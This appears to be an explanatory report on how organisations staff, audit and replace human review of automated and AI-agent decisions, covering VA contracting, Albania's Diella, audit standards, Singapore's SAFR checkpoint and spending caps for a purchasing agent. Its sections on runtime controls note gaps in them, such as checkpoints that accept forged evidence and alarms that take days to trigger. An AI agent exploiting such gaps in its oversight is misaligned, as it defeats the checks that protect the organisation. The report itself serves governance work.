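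People also made serious errors. The VA told Congress that one contract action was worth over $21 billion when the true figure was $74 million. A dashboard had miscalculated the values, and the officials who compiled the lists didn't know contracting terminology. More reviewers with the same background would probably not have caught the error.

### How many people the VA had

Simple arithmetic suggests that reviewing 90,000 contracts by hand in the 30 days that a presidential order allowed was difficult but possible, although Lavingia argued that nobody could do it. At 20 minutes per contract, the review takes 30,000 hours. If each person has 112 hours available in a month, as in the invoice example, it needs 268 people, or about 9% of the VA's contracting staff. At an hour per contract, it needs 804 people, about a quarter of the staff, and ordinary purchasing would have suffered badly.

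Contracting staff in the main purchasing offices of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) fell about 15%, from 3,050 full-time equivalents on 1 April 2025 to 2,588 on 30 November, according to *Veterans Affairs* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department's spending on contracts exceeded $78 billion in the 2025 financial year, up 166% since 2016 after inflation. Some offices told GAO that they had paused or scaled back work because of gaps in key roles, and VA officials expected the vacant posts to stay empty.

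Spending per employee is a poor measure of workload. The VA's Strategic Acquisition Center had 171 contracting staff and committed almost $44 billion, about $257 million per person, but nearly $32 billion of the department's spending went through five contracts for care outside its hospitals. The headcount is also imprecise, because GAO counts everyone in the government's contracting job series as a contracting officer, though many of them hold no warrant. A department planning its reviews should count the people who can sign separately from those who can only prepare the file.

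GAO recommended in 2024 that the VA plan for enough staff to oversee its more sensitive service contracts. The VA agreed but had not done so by January 2026.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot, would become a minister and gradually take over decisions on public tenders. The National Agency for Information Society had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). A year later, investigators were looking into alleged bid rigging at that agency, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people and don't establish that Diella favoured anyone, but they make it important to know who can change the software's instructions.

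Diella does not appear to have awarded a single contract. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing (Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)). According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. Diella is to assemble each bidder's documents from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee technical specifications, cost estimates and the evaluation of bids. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)). The government now says humans will still make the decisions, which is a large retreat from the original announcement.

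Document handling is the easiest part to automate, since a person adds little by copying a tax certificate from one office to another. Specifications need more care because a corrupt official can decide the result in advance by writing requirements that only one company meets. The tender may then attract only one bid, which leaves nothing to rank. Rama said that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU in 2025. If Diella helps to write the specification and then evaluates the bids against it, an official who reviews only the evaluation will find that the winner meets every requirement. Albania would need a second person, independent of the first, to question the requirements before the tender opens.

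## How internal auditors test human review

An invoice can have every required approval even though nobody read it. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation but report to its board, are responsible for checking whether this happens. They test internal controls, which are the checks, records and divisions of duty that make it reasonably certain the organisation will meet its objectives, such as paying only for goods it ordered and received.

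Many organisations structure these controls using a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. The framework has 17 principles under five headings: the control environment (chiefly who is responsible and whether they are competent), risk assessment, control activities (the checks themselves), information and communication, and monitoring. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to generative AI. It tells organisations to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, and to have people corroborate it in proportion to the risk.

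### Why auditors can't staff the review they test

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides the work of managing risk into three lines. It restated this model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. In the current version, as summarised in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the first line runs daily operations and their controls. The second consists of risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which may give advice but not take management decisions.

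A clerk who resolves invoice exceptions belongs to the first line, because resolving them is the control. An AI oversight officer whose approval releases a payment also belongs to the first line, despite the title.

Suppose the accounts-payable team is short-staffed in December, and the finance director borrows three internal auditors to clear exceptions. In the spring, internal audit would have to test approvals that its own staff gave. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, says auditors must avoid or mitigate even perceived impairments to their objectivity. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, external auditors may use internal auditors' work to reduce their own, but they should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent. The company might therefore have to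 pay the external auditors to repeat the tests.

Internal auditors can still review invoices as a test, provided their answer doesn't release or stop the payment. If they find an error, they report it and the first line acts on it.

The boundary between the second and third lines is looser. The IIA accepts that a head of internal audit may take on some second-line duties with safeguards. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no risk to audit's independence from responsibilities the two lines shared. That survey covered sharing work with risk specialists, so it does not support lending auditors to the payments team.

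### Testing the design

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls. Outside auditors do this under AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. Internal auditors can apply the tests in that standard to human review.

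The auditor first assesses the control's design, meaning whether it would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. To do this, the auditor questions staff, watches them work and reads the procedures, often while following one transaction from beginning to end.

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains how to test management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. The alert is staff guidance and creates no new rules. Reviewing a single invoice is a narrower task than reviewing a department's spending, but most of the alert's questions apply to both.

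An auditor can test almost nothing in a procedure that says "review the exception and approve if appropriate", because it doesn't state what the reviewer must look for. A better procedure requires the clerk to compare the quantity with the warehouse's count, the price with the order, and the bank account with the one already on file. The alert also treats a review that aims to find errors as more precise than one that only explains differences. A clerk who learns that ten of the 200 chairs are on back order has explained the difference, but if the clerk then approves the full invoice, the company still overpays by £900.

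A review's precision also depends on how detailed its figures are. Suppose the finance director compares each department's monthly spending with its budget and investigates differences above £50,000. Fifty overcharges of £900 in one department would total £45,000, too little to trigger an investigation. The same kind of review can work well for larger errors. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system estimated a company's unbilled expenses from past invoices and missed a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing. The month-end comparison of actual and expected figures caught the omission, though the accounts were delayed.

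Next, if reviewers rely on a system-generated report, the auditor needs evidence that the report is complete and accurate. For an invoice reviewer, this applies to both the AI's summary of each invoice and the queue of invoices to review. The queue is incomplete if the router leaves out incorrect invoices, so the auditor also has to sample invoices that no person saw.

COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI and not relying on it. If software matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output, the company is relying on the AI and needs records of the model's version and settings, a reasoned sampling plan, and evidence of how staff resolved exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, COSO treats this as non-reliance and expects less evidence. Counting a sample check as non-reliance seems lenient, since the company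 still depends on the AI for every entry outside the sample. Under this distinction, a company can save reviewers' time only by collecting more evidence about the software.

The auditor also checks whether reviewers can refuse a payment and know enough to judge it. Even in a well-qualified team, a review can go to someone who lacks the expertise for it. COSO gives the example of software that sent audit papers to a junior employee because someone had recorded the employee's expertise wrongly.

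Neither AS 2201 nor the alert specifies how long a review should take or how many people a company needs. The standard does list changes in transaction volume and in the key people who perform a control among the factors that make the control riskier. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the staffing calculation, including cover for absences. The lack of any such calculation is itself worth reporting.

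### Testing whether the review happens

The auditor then tests whether reviewers do what the design requires. The first step is to get a list of every exception in the period and compare its length with the router's count, because a list from the review team might leave out awkward cases.

The auditor picks a random sample from this list and adds cases where review is most likely to have failed. These might include approvals in the last hour of the month, approvals made within seconds, and cases that arrived while a specialist was on holiday. Only the random cases can support an estimate for the whole queue. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors also vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable.

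For each case, the auditor looks for proof of what the reviewer examined. For the chairs, this could be a record that the clerk opened the warehouse's count, a note of the call to the supplier, and the £900 credit note. The PCAOB alert directs auditors to check the investigation, its conclusion, and whether any necessary correction followed.

Finally, the auditor repeats the review with the same documents, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's decision. AS 2201 ranks the usual tests by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. Asking staff provides the least and is never enough on its own. Watching staff provides more, followed by inspecting documents and then repeating the control, which provides the most.

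Repeating 60 reviews at 12 minutes each takes 12 hours. In the invoice example, about one in 11 exceptions is wrong, so the 60 should include about five wrong invoices. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would have missed one or two, while reviewers who approve everything would have missed all five. A forged document can fool the auditor too, so the auditor sometimes needs evidence from outside the file.

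Under the standard, a control with occasional lapses can still be effective. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. But they must not infer that reviewers are doing their job just because the accounts contain no errors, since the software may have made few mistakes that year.

### Why a logged click is weak evidence

Most approval systems record which account approved an invoice and when. These records help show that approval came before payment and that the same account didn't also create the order, but they don't show that anyone read the invoice. The PCAOB alert says that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective.

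According to the accounting firm EY, many organisations can control the final output but can't consistently show how they reached the decision. A useful log records the documents the reviewer opened, the AI's recommendation, any change the reviewer made and the reason for it. It also records the model's version, since the software may give a different recommendation by the time the auditor repeats the review.

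Even a detailed log can't prove that the reviewer read the documents or came up with the recorded reasons. Internal auditors therefore still repeat some reviews, and they might place their own seeded errors in the queue rather than rely on results from the team's manager.

### How understaffing becomes a finding

Suppose the invoice company planned for 17 reviewers, but five left and a hiring freeze kept their posts empty. Over six months, the review backlog grew from 300 exceptions to 2,700. The median review took 20 seconds instead of the planned 12 minutes. Only one reviewer knows how to verify a changed bank account, and nobody takes over when that person is away.

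The auditor should check the 20-second review time before reporting it. The clock may start only when the reviewer opens the approval screen, after reading the documents in another system. The team's backlog is also odd, since at 20 seconds each, 12 people could clear a month's 8,000 exceptions in about four hours.

A likely explanation is that reviewers approve most cases with little scrutiny and spend a long time on the rest. If 60% of cases take 20 seconds, the other 40% could take 22 minutes each and fill all the team's hours. The auditor should therefore look at the whole spread of review times, and repeat many of the fastest reviews to see what the reviewers missed.

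Internal auditors usually write up a finding by stating the criterion, what they found, its cause and its effect. The company's own 12-minute procedure is a better criterion than an outside benchmark, because managers have already accepted it. The cause is that 12 reviewers supply only 71% of the hours the procedure requires. If the finding omitted this cause, managers might only remind everyone to take more care.

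Management, not internal audit, should decide how many people to hire. Managers could fill the five posts or find a safe way to reduce the number of exceptions, and internal audit would then test the result.

The auditor also has to say whether the control is badly designed or badly carried out. Under AS 2201, a design deficiency exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would fail to meet its objective even if it operated as designed. An operating deficiency exists when staff don't carry out a well-designed control properly, or when they lack the necessary authority or competence.

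| What the auditor finds | Probable type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rota names nobody to verify bank accounts when the specialist is away | Design | Everyone can follow the rota and the check still won't happen |
| The rota names a substitute, who doesn't call the supplier | Operating | The check would have worked if the substitute had done it |
| The substitute has had no training | Operating | The person lacks the necessary competence |
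| Reviews take 20 seconds with all 17 reviewers in post | Operating | Reviewers had time to follow the procedure |
| Reviews take 20 seconds with 12 reviewers and no budget for more | Design | The team can't give every case 12 minutes |
| The software pays any invoice that has waited ten days | Design | Payments go out unreviewed whenever the queue is long |
| The backlog grows, but no invoice goes out unreviewed | Depends on the accounts | The check comes late, and the company may not have recorded the bills |

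The fifth row is debatable because the standard doesn't mention headcount. An auditor could say that the written procedure is sound and reviewers are breaking it. But that would blame people who can't comply, and encourage managers to retrain them when the team needs more hours or fewer cases.

### When it could be a material weakness

AS 2201 grades deficiencies by severity. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe, but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, and a material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred.

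Suppose the auditor treats £5 million as material, and the 2,700 invoices in the exception backlog average £3,000 each, for a total of £8.1 million. If the company records invoices only after approval, its year-end accounts could omit all £8.1 million. The backlog could therefore be a material weakness even though the company hasn't paid an incorrect invoice.

Another control may reduce the problem. If the company records a debt whenever the warehouse receives goods, and such goods make up two-thirds of the backlog by value, only £2.7 million of bills could be missing from the accounts. Under the standard, a compensating control like this counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. A year-end review that investigates only differences above £10 million would not catch an error of this size.

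If the hurried reviews cut the detection rate from 70% to 20%, another 350 wrong invoices get through each month, which at £900 each adds up to about £3.8 million a year. The overcharges and the missing bills are each below £5 million, but the auditor must consider deficiencies together when they affect the same account. Overcharges and missing bills push expenses in opposite directions, but the auditor can't assume they will cancel out, because they may fall in different periods.

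A company can lose money without misstating its accounts. If it pays £50,000 to a fraudster and records the payment as a loss, the accounts are correct. The missing cover for bank-account checks might therefore be internal audit's most urgent finding without being a material weakness. External auditors don't have to search for lesser deficiencies, so a company that relies on them alone to test human review may never learn about the missing cover.

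If a company has a material weakness at year-end, the external auditor must issue an adverse opinion on its controls. A company that finds the problem in March can still avoid this if it fixes the control and runs it long enough before year-end for the auditor to test it. Hiring five temporary reviewers in the last week of December would probably be too late.

### What the guidance asks about reviewers

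The UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit is the most direct about reviewers' workload. The ICO's *Human review* expects organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their work. It doesn't define "manageable", but an auditor could hardly accept a reviewer spending 20 seconds on a case that the organisation thinks needs 12 minutes.

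Under the toolkit, reviewers should also have suitable qualifications and training, be independent, and be able to influence senior decisions. Organisations should log overrides with reasons, document their sampling method and target accuracy, and be able to re-examine decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The toolkit also includes optional "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether reviewers will disagree with the AI. Because the toolkit covers personal data, it doesn't directly apply to most invoices, but it can serve as a model for reviewing them.

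COSO says more about reviewers' competence than about how many are needed. It recommends qualified reviewers for all important forecasts and judgements, training that keeps up with changes in the software, and separation between the people who configure an AI and those who review its output. It suggests measures such as the size and age of the exception queue, the time staff take to clear it, and the share of decisions they override or reverse.

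Those measures would show the company's backlog, but they could make hurried reviews look like an improvement. If the 12 reviewers began approving every case in 20 seconds, the queue would disappear and clearance times would fall. Managers might see the problem only in the override and reversal rates, and reversals could take months to appear. A company that uses COSO's list should add review time and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

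The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in effect since 9 January 2025, apply to auditors rather than the people they audit. Organisations can use them to help judge whether internal audit is competent and independent enough to test human review, but they don't set a caseload for invoice clerks. The IIA's AI Auditing Framework suggests what auditors should examine in an organisation's governance and management of AI. It also leaves the number of reviewers to the organisation.

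### What surveys and inspections have found

A lack of trained accounting staff was the most common problem in adverse assessments of financial controls for 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Auditors cited it in 48.7% of their adverse assessments, and managers in 71.5% of theirs. These figures cover accounting staff in general and predate most AI agents, so they can't show how often companies have too few people to review AI decisions.

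Auditors have had trouble testing reviews. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 of them (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Inspectors in those years often cited weak testing of management reviews.

Recent results for audits as a whole are much better. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the share of the Big Four firms' inspected audits with serious deficiencies has fallen for several years, with a remarkable improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspections. As the title suggests, some people question the improvement. The US housing finance regulator has since urged the PCAOB to focus on management reviews, among other areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

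Governance of AI agents is immature at most companies. Deloitte cites surveys in which 25% of organisations had fully implemented an AI governance programme and 21% had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Even fewer appear to coordinate the three lines well. In a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, cited by the IIA, only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for this coordination. Poor coordination wastes evidence. For example, internal audit may design a test from scratch to measure how many seeded errors reviewers catch when a risk team already measures this.

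### Where auditors want more than the law requires

US law requires managers to assess their financial controls, but not to record which documents an invoice reviewer opened. More detailed rules seem unlikely soon. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* reports that in June 2026 an official in the Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting office said AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance and pointed companies to existing frameworks such as COSO's.

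The legal duty to have an outside auditor test these controls may also apply to fewer companies, because the Commission has proposed limiting it to those with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares. An advisory council of audit committee members considers that threshold too high, according to the Center for Audit Quality's newsletter *Audit Committee Insights* (2026). At companies below the threshold, internal audit might then be the only independent check on whether anyone reads the exceptions.

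Legal and audit requirements differ most where a signature has legal force. A US contracting officer's signature does, but an auditor would still want evidence that the officer read the file. The law seldom requires a person to review an ordinary invoice, but if a company tells its auditors that it relies on such reviews, they will want proof.

Companies are also setting their own expectations. FEI Daily's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework by corporate controllers and chief accounting officers that focuses on testing outcomes, because auditors often can't inspect an AI's reasoning. Repeating a sample of reviews fits this approach well because it shows both whether a decision was recorded and whether it was right.

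Recording more evidence of each review takes more staff time. Note-taking accounts for two of the 12 minutes planned for each exception. For 8,000 exceptions a month, that is 267 hours, the work of nearly three of the 17 reviewers. COSO says that the aim is "traceability, not paperwork", and software can automatically log the documents a reviewer opens. If that cut note-taking to 30 seconds per exception, it would free 200 hours a month for reading invoices.

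## Alternatives to reviewing each decision

The company in the invoice example already leaves 92,000 invoices a month to software, so it has accepted that a person needn't see everything. How much further it can go depends on why it wants people to review individual decisions at all. The case for individual review has four premises:

- Automated decisions contain harmful errors.
- People can catch enough of those errors.
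- Review can keep pace with the volume of decisions.
- Responsibility needs a person at the point of decision.

### Errors, detection and volume

If clerks used to get 2% of invoices wrong and software gets 1% wrong, a finance director might ask why the company should pay clerks to check the software. Naito replies that when mistakes are serious, the number of failures is what matters, and it rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the error rate halves while the number of invoices quadruples, the company has twice as many wrong invoices. This argument is convincing for large payments but weak for small purchases such as boxes of paper, where the extra errors may cost less than the staff who would find them.

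In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people seem unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance. Agencies can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that somebody will correct its errors, then blame frontline staff when nobody does.

The evidence from lending is less bleak, since loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender added to profit on average, especially when they learned information the software didn't have. Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" would allow human review in such cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would review that justification. Before relying on its reviewers, a company could meet the same standard of evidence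 by measuring what share of errors planted as a test they catch.

Volume is the most obvious difficulty. Overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases, as Green told the Financial Times (quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*), and AI agents can act far faster than any clerk. But a company can make its own agents wait for approval, limit how many orders they place, or hire more reviewers. Review can therefore keep pace with the company's own purchasing if the company accepts the delay and cost, which it has to weigh against the benefit of catching errors.

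### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) challenges the idea that having a person at the point of decision makes responsibility clearer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored persistent problems with the plant's filters, and the plant's designers had not given operators the reading they needed.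 An invoice reviewer who sees only the software's summary is in a similar position.

Elish also describes how the rules for certifying autopilots can put the blame on the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A purchasing system can have the same flaw if its specification requires only that it display a recommendation and a reject button, because every wrong payment then counts as the reviewer's mistake.

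A defender of individual review could answer that this is a reason to give reviewers better information and more authority, not to remove them. Elish's argument is also about whom the public blames after well-known accidents, rather than who is legally liable, and Elish accepts that operators aren't always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its technicians couldn't see the fault, and the press blamed the computer.

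It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they can control. A clerk who can open the file and refuse a payment has control over it, but not over the software's error rate, the router's threshold or the number of reviewers. An organisation therefore can't get all the responsibility it needs from individual review.

### Accountability for the whole process

Some financial regulators said much the same in 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, reports officials' warning that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. The officials said institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before AI. An earlier version of the article attributed these views to executives of the Bank of England and IOSCO, the international body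 of securities regulators. The later version names the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, so the attribution to IOSCO is doubtful.

Such checks can be inadequate and still be necessary. IOSCO's supervisory toolkit of 25 May 2026, which covers AI agents, is non-binding and doesn't prescribe particular methods, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

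Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) says regulators have conceded that human oversight cannot scale to agents. Part of its evidence comes from three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025. The Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026) does record doubts about keeping a human in the loop with agents, and says several participants wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. But the Bank reported these opinions without endorsing them, and the participants were banks and insurers, which would save money if they could review less.

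### What each substitute stops and misses

An organisation that reviews fewer decisions needs other ways to prevent or limit errors. The usual alternatives catch different errors, and all create work for someone.

| Substitute | Errors it stops | Errors it misses | Review it removes | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending limits | Very large orders, runaway totals | Wrong orders below the limit | Approval of small orders | Setting limits, dealing with blocked orders |
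| Approved supplier list | Orders from invented or unvetted suppliers | Overcharging by a listed supplier, or fraud in its name | Checking the supplier on every order | Vetting suppliers, confirming changed bank details |
| Delayed or reversible payment | Errors that somebody notices in time | Errors that nobody looks for | Urgent, night and weekend review | Recalling payments, answering suppliers |
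| Automated checking | Broken rules, records that disagree | Consistent forgeries, needless purchases | Cases that pass the checks | Updating and testing the checks |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Repeats of an error already made | One-off errors | Routine review where results are stable | Checking samples, investigating alarms |
| Named senior manager | None directly | Any error the other controls miss | None directly | Reporting, deciding on limits and budgets |

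Hard spending limits and supplier lists work well together because the limits restrict how much an agent can spend and the lists restrict whom it can pay. Employees have long worked under both. Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's financial regulator (MAS), asked why an AI agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). There is a good case for giving agents tighter boundaries, since an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

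Delaying payment can greatly reduce the number of staff needed, though the number of cases stays the same. If overnight orders can wait until morning, a company that would need 33 people to keep five reviewers on duty around the clock needs closer to eight, plus enough extra staff time to clear the morning queue. The delay only helps if someone looks at the payment while it is on hold.

Automated checks are most reliable when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a supplier is on the list. They are less reliable for matters of judgement, such as whether the company needs 200 chairs, because a second AI model may make the same mistake as the first. According to Shaping Tomorrow, some IOSCO members are already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. Naito objects that somebody must verify the overseeing system too, because a person who approves its results without doing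 so is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This verification reduces the time saved but doesn't eliminate it, since testing a checker on a sample takes much less time than repeating all its work.

Monitoring can reveal problems that a reviewer would not see in any single file. Each refused loan may look reasonable, for example, even when a thousand refusals together show that the software treats one group worse. In City AM's *Bank of England*, a speaker from the Bank describes testing models on diverse data and monitoring outcomes as part of good governance. The Bank has also introduced rules requiring banks to rerun performance tests on models that adjust themselves. In WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, the head of algorithmic trading model risk at Nomura, a Japanese bank, says these rules put "lots of pressure on us". This work takes skilled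 staff, and a clerk who has spent years resolving invoices may not be able to move into it.

A named senior manager affects errors only through other people, but can lower a spending limit, pay for more reviewers or switch the agent off, which a clerk usually cannot do. According to Shaping Tomorrow, an FSB consultation published in June 2026 takes this approach, with 12 sound practices aimed at boards and senior managers. But a manager who answers for an agent without controlling its budget or limits would become another moral crumple zone.

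Microsoft reached a similar position on individual review after running an agent for a year. It considers human review right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. But if a person must approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system one click at a time, and the company has automated very little.

### Singapore's runtime safeguards

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology companies published a design for automated checking called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The companies include OCBC, Visa and Mastercard (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). The design places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, because agents can act at speeds "beyond practical human oversight" (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore unveils safeguards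 framework for AI agents in finance*).

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains the steps. Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier £4,000. It submits a structured record of the payment, its reasons and its evidence. The checkpoint confirms that the agent is on the institution's register, then compares the payment with a rulebook drawn from company policy, regulation and the customer's instructions. It then assigns one of four outcomes:

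- **Deny.** The payment does not go out.
- **Escalate.** A person reviews it first.
- **Auto-execute.** It goes out without review.
- **Observe.** It goes out, but the system flags it for monitoring.

A tamper-evident log records the result. The agent can produce this record itself, or the institution can install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway seems safer for agents the institution doesn't fully trust, because it doesn't depend on them to report their own actions.

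The boundary between "escalate" and "observe" matters most for staffing. Moving 1,000 payments a month from "escalate" to "observe" saves 200 hours of review at 12 minutes each, but the errors among those payments go through, and someone still has to look at the flags. The checkpoint also can't verify the agent's evidence, so records copied from a forged invoice would satisfy the rulebook.

SAFR is a proposal rather than a regulatory standard. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and MAS did not commit to making it mandatory when asked (Fintech News Singapore). On 19 November, MAS's managing director still considered safeguards too weak for consumers to share their financial login details with AI agents (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks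 check an outside agent's identity and authority.

### Flow-by-Flow

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits how much work reviewers receive without judging whether any of it is correct. Naito wants to avoid such judgements before work reaches reviewers because software can get them wrong, and having people make them would use up the time the design is meant to protect.

The system counts things that make a submission slow to review, such as pages and references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions and treats any result below one as one. It then multiplies the results together, using weights that each institution estimates from its own records of review time.

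The score could be applied to bids for a public contract, with equal weights of one. If the median bid has 40 pages and ten attachments, a bid with 80 pages and 30 attachments would score 2 × 3 = 6. A bid with 20 pages and 100 attachments would score 1 × 10 = 10, because a page count below the median counts as 1 and so can't offset the extra attachments.

Submissions with low scores go straight into the queue, up to an allowance for each submitter. The rest require time from the submitter. In Naito's example, a person with a verified identity has to wait before each one enters the queue. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other submitters. Reviewers then work through the queue under Naito's cap on hours.

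The design stops submitters from flooding reviewers with long AI-written documents, but a short fraudulent bid gets in as easily as an honest one. People still have to review everything that enters, so Flow-by-Flow protects individual review more than it replaces it. It also adds the work of verifying identities, maintaining the score and hearing complaints about delay. Under Naito's assumed figures, the design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. If submitters learn to get around it within about six years, it has no advantage in most of the simulations.

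It suits public tenders, which anyone can enter, better than it suits a company's own purchasing agent. A public buyer would still need to check that making some bidders wait is compatible with its duty to treat all bidders equally.

### An agent that places 5,000 small orders a day

Suppose a company's agent places 5,000 orders a day for toner, gloves and spare parts across hundreds of sites, at an average of £60 each. If a person spends three minutes approving each order, review takes 250 hours a day. With 20 working days a month and the same 95.2 usable hours per reviewer as in the invoice example, the company needs 53 FTE.

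The company then introduces an approved supplier list and hard spending limits. An order skips review only if it costs £150 or less and its supplier is on the list. In this example, 300 orders a day go to unlisted suppliers and another 100 exceed the limit. These orders are harder to judge, so reviewers get six minutes for each.

| Work | Hours a day before | Hours a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Approving all 5,000 orders at three minutes | 250 | – |
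| Reviewing 300 orders from unlisted suppliers at six minutes | – | 30 |
| Reviewing 100 orders above the limit at six minutes | – | 10 |
| Vetting eight suppliers at 45 minutes | – | 6 |
| Adjusting limits | – | 1 |
| Checking a random 100 of the other 4,600 orders at three minutes | – | 5 |
| **Total** | **250** | **52** |

The change saves 198 hours a day and cuts the team from 53 FTE to 11. The saving depends heavily on the supplier list. If 1,000 orders a day went to unlisted suppliers instead of 300, the team's workload would be 122 hours a day, not counting the extra vetting.

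Reviewing fewer orders also lets more errors through. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 orders are wrong, 15 of them are among the 400 that people still review, and reviewers catch half of the wrong orders they see. Full review would stop 25 errors a day, while reviewing only the 400 stops seven or eight. If the additional errors also average £60 and the company loses their full value, they cost £1,050 a day. Full review would be worth restoring only if reviewers cost less than about £5.30 an hour. Green's framework also supports limiting review here, since it favours mainly automating decisions that need little discretion when the algorithm is trustworthy.

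The average does not show the risk of a fault that affects many orders at once. Suppose the agent starts doubling every quantity. The average order rises to £120, still under the £150 limit. The agent normally spends £300,000 a day, so a daily cap of £330,000 would stop it only after it had bought £165,000 of unneeded goods. If the agent spreads its orders over ten hours, an hourly cap of £33,000 would stop it after 33 minutes, with £16,500 of unneeded goods. The hourly cap would also block legitimate orders during some busy periods, so somebody with authority to raise it has to be on duty.

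Smaller faults may not reach any cap. If 3% of the unseen orders were wrong, instead of the usual 0.76%, the random sample would contain about three errors a day. An alarm set at four errors would take nearly three working days to go off on average, even if the person checking the sample missed nothing. By then almost 400 wrong orders would have gone through. The same alarm would go off by mistake about twice a year. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but give the company more false alarms to investigate.

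### Where the law still requires a person

The law generally lets a private company choose whether to review each routine purchase, such as toner, or rely on other controls. A lender has less freedom, because it can't substitute a spending cap or a monitoring report when an applicant uses a legal right to human review, such as those in the UK, the EU and soon Colorado. A lending decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if a person is meaningfully involved in making it.

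The EU AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers, which applies from December 2027, doesn't require them to review every credit application unless the provider's instructions do.

Public purchases still need an official with authority to bind the state, and spending from the EU's own budget still needs a second person to check each operation. A federal agency that wanted an agent to place 5,000 orders a day would first have to establish which official's authority each order used.
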